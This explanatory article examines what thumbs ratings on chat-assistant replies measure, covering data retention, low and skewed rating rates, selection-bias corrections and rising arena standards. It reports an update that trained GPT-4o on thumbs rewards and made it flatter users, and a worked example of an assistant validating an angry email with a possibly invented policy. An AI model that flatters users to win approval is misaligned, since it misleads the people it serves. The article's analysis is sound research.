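# What Thumbs-Up Ratings on Single Replies Measure About Chat Assistants

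## The rating button and how companies use the clicks

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer requests in ordinary language. Each reply has a pair of buttons below it, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Clicking one gives that reply a thumbs rating, which is a voluntary positive or negative mark from the user. Companies use these ratings to monitor the live product, to decide whether a new version should replace the old one, and to train the models.

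Suppose an employee learns that her manager has put her on a third weekend shift in a row. She writes a furious email, pastes it into an assistant and asks whether to send it. The assistant replies that she has every right to be angry, that her employer's policy forbids such a rota, and that she should send the email, which it redrafts more tidily. She feels understood and clicks thumbs-up. The company that runs the assistant learns from the click that she liked something about the reply, but not whether the policy exists, whether the manager will change the rota, or whether she will keep her job.

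### What the user clicks and what the company keeps

Gemini's buttons are labeled "Good response" and "Bad response". After clicking, a user can pick a reason, type a comment or attach files, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. In ChatGPT, the thumbs-down is also a way to report a conversation. OpenAI tells users to tap it, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". A count of thumbs-downs therefore includes both dull answers and safety or legal concerns, unless the company sorts them by the reason given.

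The design of the buttons also affects what people tell the company. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. At the time, clicking either thumb opened a text box with checkboxes for whether the reply was helpful, honest and harmless. They concluded that the interface encourages quick, individual comments on how well the model performed and discourages discussion among users. The employee can mark her reply as good or bad, but the interface gives her no way to discuss with other users whether an assistant should coach people through quarrels with their managers.

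When a user rates one reply, the company stores much more than that reply. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even when the user has opted out of training. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves their activity, submitting feedback still sends Google up to the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it.

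OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. However, the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that a thumbs click can release a conversation for training, and that the owner of an organisation's account can switch the rating button off. Someone who has pasted in an argument with a named manager may reasonably prefer not to rate the reply.

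### Monitoring, launching and training

Monitoring is the least demanding use of ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, after the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, its staff spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, which is nearly enough for detecting problems. The people who click don't have to resemble the people who don't, as long as the same sort of people keep clicking from week to week.

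*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about a year of conversations that Claude users had submitted with feedback. The share of exchanges with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared to rise over that period, but the researchers could not say why. The assistant may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or a different mix of people may have started sending feedback.

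To decide whether to launch a new version, companies usually run an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. The assignment is random because people who seek out a new version differ from people who stay with the old one. OpenAI runs the A/B test after automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, choices between replies shown side by side and patterns of use.

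Companies can base their decisions on measures other than thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta ran seven-day A/B tests that measured engagement, meaning how broadly and how deeply people used the characters. Seven of eight newly deployed models beat the baseline, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. A week is long enough to see whether people chat more. In the employee's case, it might also be long enough to capture the manager's answer, but not the employee's next pay review.

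Training is the most demanding use of ratings, because the clicks change what the assistant will write in future. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People could not score every trial reply, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the scores. These predictions are only approximate. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on feedback from users of a large Chinese assistant. On a test set split evenly between good and bad reactions, it was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the best general-purpose model they tried and 50% for random guessing.

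Companies have used thumbs ratings in training in quite different ways. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that for GPT-4, OpenAI took replies that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added comparisons that it had labelled separately, and trained reward models to reduce invented facts. The clicks were used to find errors, and other data helped teach the model to correct them. OpenAI used thumbs more directly in its April 2025 update, which added a reward based on the ratings themselves. It withdrew that update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a more modest role for thumbs feedback, as one of the signals that teach a model to apply the company's written principles.

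Meta's developers tried the direct route and drew back from it. They trained a separate predictor for each of several user signals, including a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a "love" emoji. The thumbs-up predictor learned from a simple label: 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up, 0 otherwise. Silence thus counted the same as disapproval. The quantity such a predictor estimates is a product,

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \text{rating rate} \times \text{positive share},$$

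where the rating rate is the share of all replies that receive any rating and the positive share is the share of rated replies that users rated positively. Suppose that users rate 2% of replies in one style and half of those ratings are positive, while they rate 1% of replies in another style and nine in ten are positive. The first style scores 1% and the second 0.9%, so the predictor favours the style that raters liked much less. In the end Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs-up predictor, along with one for whether the user carries on chatting, only as a help in choosing examples for the model to imitate. Their main reward came from paid annotators, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

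### Thumbs ratings, pairwise votes and paid raters

Much of what researchers know about which replies users prefer comes from methods other than thumbs-up ratings. The best known is the arena, a public site that ranks models from pairwise votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original one in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or clicks "tie" or "both are bad". The designers preferred votes to scores out of ten because many different people are unlikely to share one grading standard. Google also collects pairwise votes inside a product, occasionally showing users of AI Studio, its tool for developers, two replies and asking which they prefer.

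The arithmetic behind an arena ranking makes plain what a vote leaves out. Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every model doesn't change these chances. If both replies urge the employee to send her email and she votes for the warmer one, her vote raises one model above the other but doesn't show whether either gave decent advice. She can click "both are bad" to report bad advice, but only if she recognises it.

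A thumbs rating is an absolute judgment of one reply against whatever standard the user has in mind. It can in principle show that a reply was poor. But some users may be stricter than others, and a user who sees only one reply never learns what a more cautious reply would have advised. Hong and colleagues make a similar point against arenas, that people in real use mostly see one reply at a time. Their intuition that a dislike is an immediate reaction rather than a deliberate assessment is plausible, but they did not measure it. Rating is also optional. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers a workplace coding assistant whose users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns.

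*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that verdicts on single replies agree poorly with verdicts on pairs. Annotators scored replies from 1 to 7 one at a time, and the researchers also collected scores for the same replies shown in pairs. The verdicts differed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Two scores can tie, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a reversal, but the figure is still high. The researchers attribute the mismatch to people attending to different qualities when they can see a second reply.

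Paid annotators and study participants rate what someone assigns to them, so their ratings don't depend on who chooses to click. They usually have instructions, too. Google's reviewers assess whether a reply was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better replies. Meta's annotators answered set questions, such as whether the model had refused a request for no good reason. But annotators and participants don't have the user's stake in the conversation. An annotator reading the employee's conversation might notice at once that the draft accuses the manager of lying, but wouldn't know what the manager is like.

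In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read transcripts of sessions in which an assistant guided people through recipes and household repairs, and rated each session from the user's point of view. Their ratings averaged 2.7 out of 5, while users' own ratings averaged 3.44 across the whole dataset. The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter criteria. It could equally reflect things missing from the transcripts, such as how the food turned out.

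A finding from one instrument can therefore suggest what another might find, but can seldom establish it. If people in an arena reliably favour a trait, it is a fair guess that the trait also earns thumbs-ups, though the guess is weaker if the trait stands out only by contrast with a second reply. The size of the effect does not transfer, and a win rate cannot be converted into a positive share. Chiang and colleagues found that arena votes agree well with those of expert raters, which is a reason to trust the crowd's votes. But both groups were comparing pairs, so the agreement is not evidence that pairwise preferences predict thumbs ratings.

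### Four things a rating might measure

Even a perfectly recorded thumbs-up could measure any of at least four things. In the employee's case, these can be judged at different times.

| Possible target | What it would mean for the employee | When anyone could know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentary satisfaction: how pleased the user is on reading | She feels understood | At once |
| Correctness: whether the reply's claims are true | Company policy really does forbid the rota | When someone looks it up |
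| Helpfulness: how far the reply advances what the user was trying to do | The manager changes her shifts | Some days later |
| Long-term benefit: how much better off the user is weeks or months on | Her job and her dealings with the manager are in better shape than they would otherwise have been | Months later, and only against an estimate of what would have happened anyway |

For many requests the four nearly coincide. Had she asked for a spreadsheet formula, she could have pasted it in, watched it work and clicked, and her pleasure would have been good evidence of the rest. The recipe and repair sessions fit this picture: users who finished a task gave an average of 4.17, against 3.05 from those who never started one. (Some of that may run the other way, since people who dislike an assistant give up on it.)

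In the email example, a reply could please the user without being accurate, useful or good for her, and it could have one of these qualities without the others. If the policy does not exist, she was pleased by something false. A reply that only quoted the real policy would be accurate but of little use, since she asked whether to send the email. If the email gets her weekends back but her manager passes her over for promotion in spring, the reply helped her get what she wanted and still left her worse off. An assistant that told her to wait a day and cut the second paragraph might have saved her a good deal of trouble and received a thumbs-down.

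Something like this does happen. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations and found users who had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These cases don't establish how common the pattern is, and they could be identified because the users returned to the same conversation. If the employee had rated the draft on Monday and described the fallout in a new chat a week later, the rating would not have changed, because Anthropic does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations. That policy is a sensible protection of privacy, but it also means that the rating is not linked to the outcome.

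OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes long-term usefulness from "whether you liked the answer in the moment" and promises better ways to measure it. One of its examples is close to the employee's: a user is preparing for a tough conversation with a boss, and ChatGPT offers practice scenarios or a pep talk so that the user can walk in feeling confident. The example ends before the conversation takes place, so it doesn't cover whether the conversation goes well. OpenAI also treats people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, which would include the employee who comes back for help with the manager's furious answer.

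A user's thumbs-up can affect a later model only through several steps. The user reads the reply, judges it with what she knows at that moment, and may rate it. The company then counts the rating with the others and may train on it. Users read and judge most replies without rating them.

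## Who rates a reply, and how silence distorts the average

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold on a reply and attach a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The rest include replies that users disliked, replies they thought were good, and replies to people who didn't know about the heart. A company with millions of users can still collect plenty of ratings at this rate, but the rated replies are unlikely to resemble the unrated ones, because people often click for reasons that depend on how the reply turned out.

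### How many replies get a rating

Users of other assistants rate replies more often, though still rarely. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) covers an assistant inside the health records system of an academic medical center. Over about seven months, doctors, nurses and other staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, users rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. The physicians were volunteers, and Griot and colleagues suspect that curiosity and a liking for technology explain some of their heavy use. When the hospital opened the assistant to everyone, the number of users grew to 1,028 and the volume of feedback fell.

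The rate also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. The Google programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated about 0.6% of turns but left ratings in about 2% of conversations, because a conversation averaged nearly six turns. A company that reports its rate per conversation can therefore make the same ratings look about three times as common.

| Assistant | Mark | Rating rate | Positive share |
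| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Heart | About 0.1% of messages | Positive marks only |
| Google's coding assistant (*Reading Between the Lines*) | Thumbs | About 0.6% of turns | – |
| Medical center's records assistant (Unell and colleagues) | Thumbs | 1.6% of interactions | 67% of the 878 ratings analysed |
| Brussels hospital pilot (Griot and colleagues) | Thumbs | 5.8% of replies | 53% of 47 ratings |

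Users' own accounts of their habits give a very different impression. In the ChatGPT survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs at some point, and about half of those said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. The survey sought out people who give feedback, so the 76% doesn't apply to users in general. The answers about frequency also refer to uses of ChatGPT rather than individual replies, so someone who reads twenty replies per visit and rates one could truthfully answer "every time" while rating only 5% of replies.

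People rate far more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants were told to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations, and the lowest individual rate was 67%. The true response rate may be higher, because one analysis could take several conversations. Eleven trial participants don't represent the general public, but the gap between their rate and 1% suggests that much of the silence elsewhere comes from leaving the rating up to the user.

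### Why people click and why they don't

There is little direct evidence on why users don't rate replies. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 ChatGPT users who said they hadn't given feedback through the interface why they hadn't. Twenty-seven didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and felt no need, and seven weren't sure how. Only one was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would lead to improvements. The survey didn't list privacy as a reason, so it can't measure how many people hold back because a click may send the company their whole conversation. ChatGPT was only about six months old at the time, and more people may know about the buttons now.

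The 17 satisfied users matter most for the average because they stayed silent precisely when the replies were good. Griot and colleagues suspect the same of their physicians, since a busy doctor had little reason to rate a reply that was good enough. They think the pressure of work on the wards and the extra clicks needed to give a reason also discouraged ratings. These are guesses, since they did not interview the physicians about it, but 13 of the 18 ratings that came with a written comment were thumbs-downs, which fits their explanation.

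Dissatisfied users have more feedback to give, but they often don't give it through the rating button. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about giving chat assistants feedback of any kind, including typed corrections. When an answer went wrong, the interviewees commonly rephrased the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. Unlike a thumbs-down, rephrasing may produce a better answer within seconds. Several interviewees also found it hard to explain what was wrong with a reply. The five inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some said they hadn't known that feedback was possible.

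In their typed messages, users complain far more often than they praise. An automated analysis in *Reading Between the Lines* found negative sentiment in about 7% of the programmers' turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in public chat logs, negative feedback was frequent in later messages and positive feedback was rare. Users have a practical reason to complain, since a complaint can get the answer fixed, but none to praise.

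Thumbs ratings, by contrast, are often mostly positive. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues report that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Users may be more likely to type when they are annoyed and to click when they are pleased. A heart or thumbs-up is a quick way to say thank you, and Han and colleagues found that Meta's users often give hearts to end a conversation on a warm note. None of these studies tested whether people divide their reactions in this way.

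Some raters hope to improve the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked about motive only among the 152 respondents who had written comments as well as clicking, and the most common answer was wanting to contribute to AI development. Only 17 of them had ever heard back from OpenAI. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay users and staff, found that feedback features often didn't mention any direct benefit to users and rarely thanked them. Test users liked a brief thank-you message, and several saw it as a sign that someone would take their feedback seriously. If such a message encourages people to rate again, a company could change how often users rate replies, and perhaps the share of ratings that are positive, without changing the model.

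### Which users and conversations are over-represented

Some groups rate replies more often than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to have given thumbs ratings, though the association was weak. At the medical center that Unell and colleagues studied, residents (doctors still in specialist training) used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more. Primary care departments and inpatient units also supplied more than their share of the ratings.

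This matters because the groups rate quite differently. Nurse practitioners gave a thumbs-down in 17% of their ratings, physicians in 33% and patient flow coordinators in 69%. In cardiology, physicians gave a thumbs-down to 9 of the 10 replies they rated, and nurse practitioners to 1 of 40. Pooling those 50 ratings gives a thumbs-down rate of 20%. If the two groups received equal numbers of replies, they should count equally, which would give 46%. The physicians who explained their ratings complained of false information and missing clinical details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific answers, but with only ten physician ratings, a few replies that happened to be bad could also account for much of the difference.

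Unell and colleagues trained simple models to predict a thumbs-down before the assistant had written its reply, and found the user's job and department at least as informative as the text of the question. Given one rejected and one accepted interaction, a model using only job and department ranked the rejected one as riskier 68% of the time. A model using only the question's text did so 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap, and department also partly reflects the kind of work staff bring to the assistant. Still, a fair part of what a thumbs-down records can be predicted without seeing the reply.

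The type of conversation also affects who leaves a rating. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in what they call AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing. The employee who asked for help with her furious email was doing personal writing, and the reply made her feel understood, so her conversation was the kind that attracts hearts. Someone who asks how to convert a file, gets the right answer and closes the window is more likely to leave no rating. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even when refusing was right. A company that averages its hearts will therefore learn much more about warm, personal exchanges than about the rest of its traffic. Hostile raters can distort the average further by marking replies in bad faith.

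### How uneven clicking changes the positive share

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Thumbs ratings fit this description if satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting error in the average.

Let $q$ be the share of all replies that satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs-up at rate $a$, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down at rate $d$. Then a fraction $qa$ of all replies receives a thumbs-up and a fraction $(1-q)d$ receives a thumbs-down, so

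$$\text{positive share} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)d}.$$

If $a$ and $d$ are equal, they cancel and the positive share equals $q$, however low they are. Even a rating rate of 0.1% would add some random noise but no bias if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click.

Suppose that 80% of replies satisfy the user, that satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.5% of the time, and that dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 4% of the time. Out of 100,000 replies, the 80,000 satisfying ones get 400 thumbs-ups and the other 20,000 get 800 thumbs-downs. Only 400 of the 1,200 ratings, or 33%, are positive, even though 80% of the replies satisfied the user.

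Suppose next that the company makes the thumbs-up button easier to find, and $a$ rises to 0.75%. The same 80,000 good replies now receive 600 thumbs-ups, and the positive share rises to 43%, even though no reply has improved. The company would have had to raise $q$ from 80% to about 86% to get the same increase with the old button.

| Per 100,000 replies | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs | Positive share |
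| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start: $q$ = 80%, $a$ = 0.5%, $d$ = 4% | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| Satisfied users click more: $a$ = 0.75% | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Replies improve: $q$ = 86% | 430 | 560 | 43% |

The table shows why a company should look at the numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs per reply, and not only at the positive share. Thumbs-downs fall when replies improve, but don't change when the thumbs-up button becomes easier to use. They distinguish the two cases only if $d$ has stayed the same. If dissatisfied users had also grown tired of complaining, thumbs-downs would have fallen even if replies had not improved.

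The same doubt applies to many encouraging trends. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 pieces of feedback on another assistant for clinicians. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, which the researchers consider consistent with their fixes having worked. The fixes quite likely did work, since they addressed specific faults that users had reported. But the share could also have fallen because frustrated clinicians stopped reporting errors or stopped using the assistant. The figures are shares of the feedback received, so they can't show which explanation is right.

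An A/B test doesn't fully remove the problem either, because users in both groups still decide whether to click after reading the reply. If the new version is chattier and satisfied users feel more inclined to thank it, $a$ rises only in the group using that version.

The formula simplifies by assuming that satisfied users never click thumbs-down and dissatisfied users never click thumbs-up. In the Brussels pilot, one physician gave a thumbs-down because the assistant couldn't see a patient's cancer history, but praised it in the attached comment. Another gave a thumbs-up but complained that the assistant had misreported an eye operation. If such cases are rare, they change the result only slightly.

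### Why ratings alone cannot reveal the true share

A company's dashboard shows thumbs-ups per reply and thumbs-downs per reply. The company wants to know $q$, but these two rates depend on three unknowns, $q$, $a$ and $d$. In the example, the rates are 0.4% and 0.8%. Those rates would result from $q$ = 80%, $a$ = 0.5% and $d$ = 4%. They would also result if only half of the replies satisfied users, with $a$ = 0.8% and $d$ = 1.6%, or if a third did and everyone clicked 1.2% of the time. More data would make the two rates more precise but would not help the company choose among these explanations.

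Claude's positive share of 75.7% also depends on who chose to rate. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, about 76% of replies satisfied the user. If dissatisfied users were eight times as likely to click, as in the example, the figure would be 96%. If satisfied users were twice as likely to click, it would be 61%. Sharma and colleagues caution that raters are self-selected and advise against comparing rates in this data with rates in general traffic. They consider trends over time more informative, which is reasonable as long as the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users hold steady.

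Researchers studying recommender systems for films, songs or products met this problem long before chat assistants existed. People mostly rate things they chose, and they choose things they expect to like. Researchers can ask people to rate randomly picked items as well, and compare those ratings with the ones people give to their own choices. They can also model how people come to rate things and correct for it, as Schnabel and colleagues did in 2016.

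### Correcting the average with assumptions about raters

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the second approach to chat assistants. The method first sorts interactions by topic. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups prompts with similar numbers. Coding questions might form one group and requests for stories another.

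The method then estimates quality within each topic and averages the results, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic. A plain average weights each topic by its share of the ratings. Suppose half of an assistant's traffic is about recipes, where 90% of replies satisfy users, and half is about taxes, where 50% do. The true average is 70%. If users rate 4% of tax replies and 1% of recipe replies, then 1,000 replies on each topic yield 40 tax ratings, 20 of them positive, and 10 recipe ratings, 9 of them positive. The plain average is 29 out of 50, or 58%, while reweighting the topics by traffic gives the correct 70%.

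It does so only because, in this example, satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic click equally often. If people with a tax problem are more likely to click when the answer was bad, the 50% for taxes is wrong, and reweighting the topics won't fix it. The method's last step therefore lets the two click rates differ within each topic. That brings back the three unknowns, which Morandi and Viswanathan handle by adding priors. A prior is a range of values that an analyst considers plausible before looking at the data, and the model combines it with the data to produce an estimate.

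They use two informative priors, both about how often users rate replies. The first puts the share of replies that satisfied users rate at around 7%, most likely between 4% and 11%. The second puts dissatisfied users at around 2.5 times as likely to rate, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6 times. They deliberately put no informative prior on quality, since that would come close to assuming the answer.

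To test the method, they needed replies whose quality they already knew, so they took 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each reply from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. The clustering program could place only about half of the replies in a topic, and they dropped the rest. 62.5% of replies were satisfactory by GPT-4's scores. They then simulated users who clicked at rates that varied by topic and were more likely to click after a bad reply.

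In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to click a rating, depending on the topic. The plain average of the ratings was 26%, 36 points too low. Reweighting by topic without the informative priors raised the estimate only to 36%. The estimates from the four models with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points, and one of them was too high, at 85%. With the informative priors, the estimate was 55%, about 8 points too low.

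Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the exercise with other strengths of bias:

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Error of the plain average | Error with the informative priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 to 1 | 18 points | 4 points |
| 10 to 1 | 36 points | 8 points |
| 30 to 1 | 43 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract reports an error of 25 to 43 points for the plain average across this range, against 4 to 13 for the corrected estimate, but in the detailed results the plain average is off by 2.5 points in the mildest case. When satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, the correction made the estimate worse, because its priors were set for a bias that wasn't there.

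The corrected estimate is also imprecise. In 50 further simulations, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide. Reporting a range of roughly 40% to 80% is much better than reporting 26% with confidence, but a range that wide could not detect an improvement from 80% to 86%.

The simulation was an easier test of the method than a live product would be. The simulated users never clicked the wrong thumb, and they rated 17% of replies, about ten times the rate at the medical center. Their basic click rates ranged from 2% to 12%, so the prior's central value of 7% was exactly in the middle. The simulation also treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, so it shows whether the method can recover those scores, but not whether any user was satisfied.

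A company also cannot find the right model by checking which one best predicts the clicks. The model that only reweighted by topic predicted them almost as well as the one with the informative priors, but its estimate of the true quality was off by 26 points. The two models differed in their estimates for the replies that nobody had rated.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a live deployment in which the quality estimated from ratings was 34% and the true figure was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have been about nine and a half times as likely to click as satisfied ones, which is possible. But the figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi wrote with another colleague, and the 83% is a value they describe as "recovered", so this example is weak evidence of how large the error usually is.

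The 83% is also hard to reconcile with their advice on setting the priors. They suggest that a company double the thumbs-ups per reply on its dashboard to get a central value for $a$, and use the ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups as a central value for $d/a$. This shortcut assumes that about half of all replies satisfy the user. They say the priors are wide enough to allow for any true value from 30% to 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Their own example of a commercial product lies outside that range. For the assistant in the worked example, with 0.4% thumbs-ups and 0.8% thumbs-downs, the shortcut gives $a$ = 0.8% and $d/a$ = 2. Those values fit the dashboard exactly if $q$ is 50%, but the true value is 80%.

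Their sounder suggestion is to compare the estimate with a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged separately. If a company draws that set at random from all its replies, rated and unrated, it gets an estimate of $q$ that doesn't depend on who chose to rate.

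## What a rater can judge at the moment of clicking

Even if every user rated every reply, the ratings would still depend on users' standards as well as on the replies. A user compares how good a reply seems to her with how good she thinks it should be, so her rating of the same reply can change if her standards change.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, turn this comparison into a simple model of an arena vote. A voter perceives the quality of two replies as $q_A$ and $q_B$. She also has a threshold $r$, the quality a reply must reach before she accepts it. She clicks "both are bad" when even the better reply falls short:

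$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

Suppose a rater rejects both replies if neither meets her threshold, and otherwise votes for the better one. If she scores reply A 7 and reply B 5, and her threshold is 6, she votes for A. If her threshold rises to 8, she rejects both, although A is still better than B by the same margin. She would also reject both if her threshold stayed at 6 but she read more closely and found flaws that lowered the scores to 5 and 3.

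### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Users often complain that an assistant has become worse. Sometimes they are right, since companies update models without changing the product's name. Chen and colleagues tested whether verdicts also become harsher when the models stay the same. They analysed 1,260,967 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Some were dated versions that a company promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were models that anyone could download. Voters learned the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation could not sway them.

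For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in mid-2023 and at least fifty in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Most pairs did not stay on the site that long, so the trend for the whole period comes from joining many short, overlapping runs. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

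When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That share showed no trend between January and August 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share did fall in the first months of the data, when the site had few votes on a small set of models. Careless voting would have pushed it towards one half, so its steadiness in 2024 suggests that voters could still tell the models apart and had become harder to please.

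They might also have been asking harder questions. The public log omits the text of the prompts but includes labels for language, difficulty and whether they involve code or mathematics. Adjusting for these labels barely changed the trend, and on easy English prompts the rise was still 1.30 points a month, though prompts could have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. The rise also appeared between changes to the voting page. It appeared among models whose replies kept a stable length too, which makes it less likely that companies had quietly changed how they ran the models.

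A change in who votes doesn't explain the rise either. Among 24,508 voters whose votes span at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, based on far fewer votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. Later newcomers were also stricter. Their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

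Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which is consistent with their standards changing slowly with experience. The models on the site improved a lot between May 2023 and August 2024. By the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, an average model from the last month would score about 78% against one from the first. But visitors rejected both replies in 19.4% of all battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so that share alone would not have shown the improvement.

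These votes run only to August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since then. Arena visitors also chose to compare AI models, so the general public may have become pickier at a different pace.

### Correcting for the drift with frozen models

If standards rise for all models together, a company can measure the rise on models it knows haven't changed and subtract it from the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen frozen models with plenty of votes. For each model, they estimated how much harsher verdicts became from month to month using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those monthly changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

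Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 15% in January to 21% in June, while the share on other frozen pairs rises by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the model's 6 leaves 1 point that could be particular to the model. None of the eighteen models had changed, so a perfect correction would have left no trend. Before the correction, seventeen of them appeared to be getting worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19.

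The method cannot show why the voters changed, because a higher threshold and closer reading produce the same votes. A frozen model also keeps receiving new prompts, so a general shift towards harder prompts would look like a change in standards. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts with saved replies would make a stricter reference, because only the judges could vary.

### What rising standards mean for thumbs ratings

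Chen and colleagues studied only arena votes, so extending these results to thumbs ratings is an inference. We might expect something similar because a thumbs rating is also an absolute verdict. In the same notation, a user who clicks gives a thumbs-up if $q \geq r$ and a thumbs-down if $q < r$. A higher threshold $r$ would turn some thumbs-ups into thumbs-downs. But a user who has become harder to please can also stop clicking, which would lower the number of thumbs-ups without adding any thumbs-downs.

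The size of the drift may not carry over to ratings of single replies either, partly because an arena voter clicks "both are bad" only when both replies fail. If the two replies failed equally often and independently, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% in the fourteen pairs would mean that the failure rate for single replies rose from 39% to 48%. Real replies to a hard prompt tend to fail together, so these figures are only rough estimates.

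A drift of one or two points a month would hardly affect the monitoring OpenAI does in the days after an update, since standards would move by only about a tenth of a point in two days. An A/B test would also be fairly safe, because both groups rate in the same weeks and so by the same standard. Comparing this year's positive share with last year's would be less reliable. Even if exactly the same people kept rating, the share could stay flat while the replies improved, or fall while their quality stayed the same.

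A company could apply the arena remedy by continuing to serve an old version to a small, randomly chosen group of users. Their ratings would show how far users' standards had moved. But those users would get worse replies, which may be hard to justify for long. Asking people to rate saved replies again every few months would avoid this problem, but the raters would not be judging answers to their own questions.

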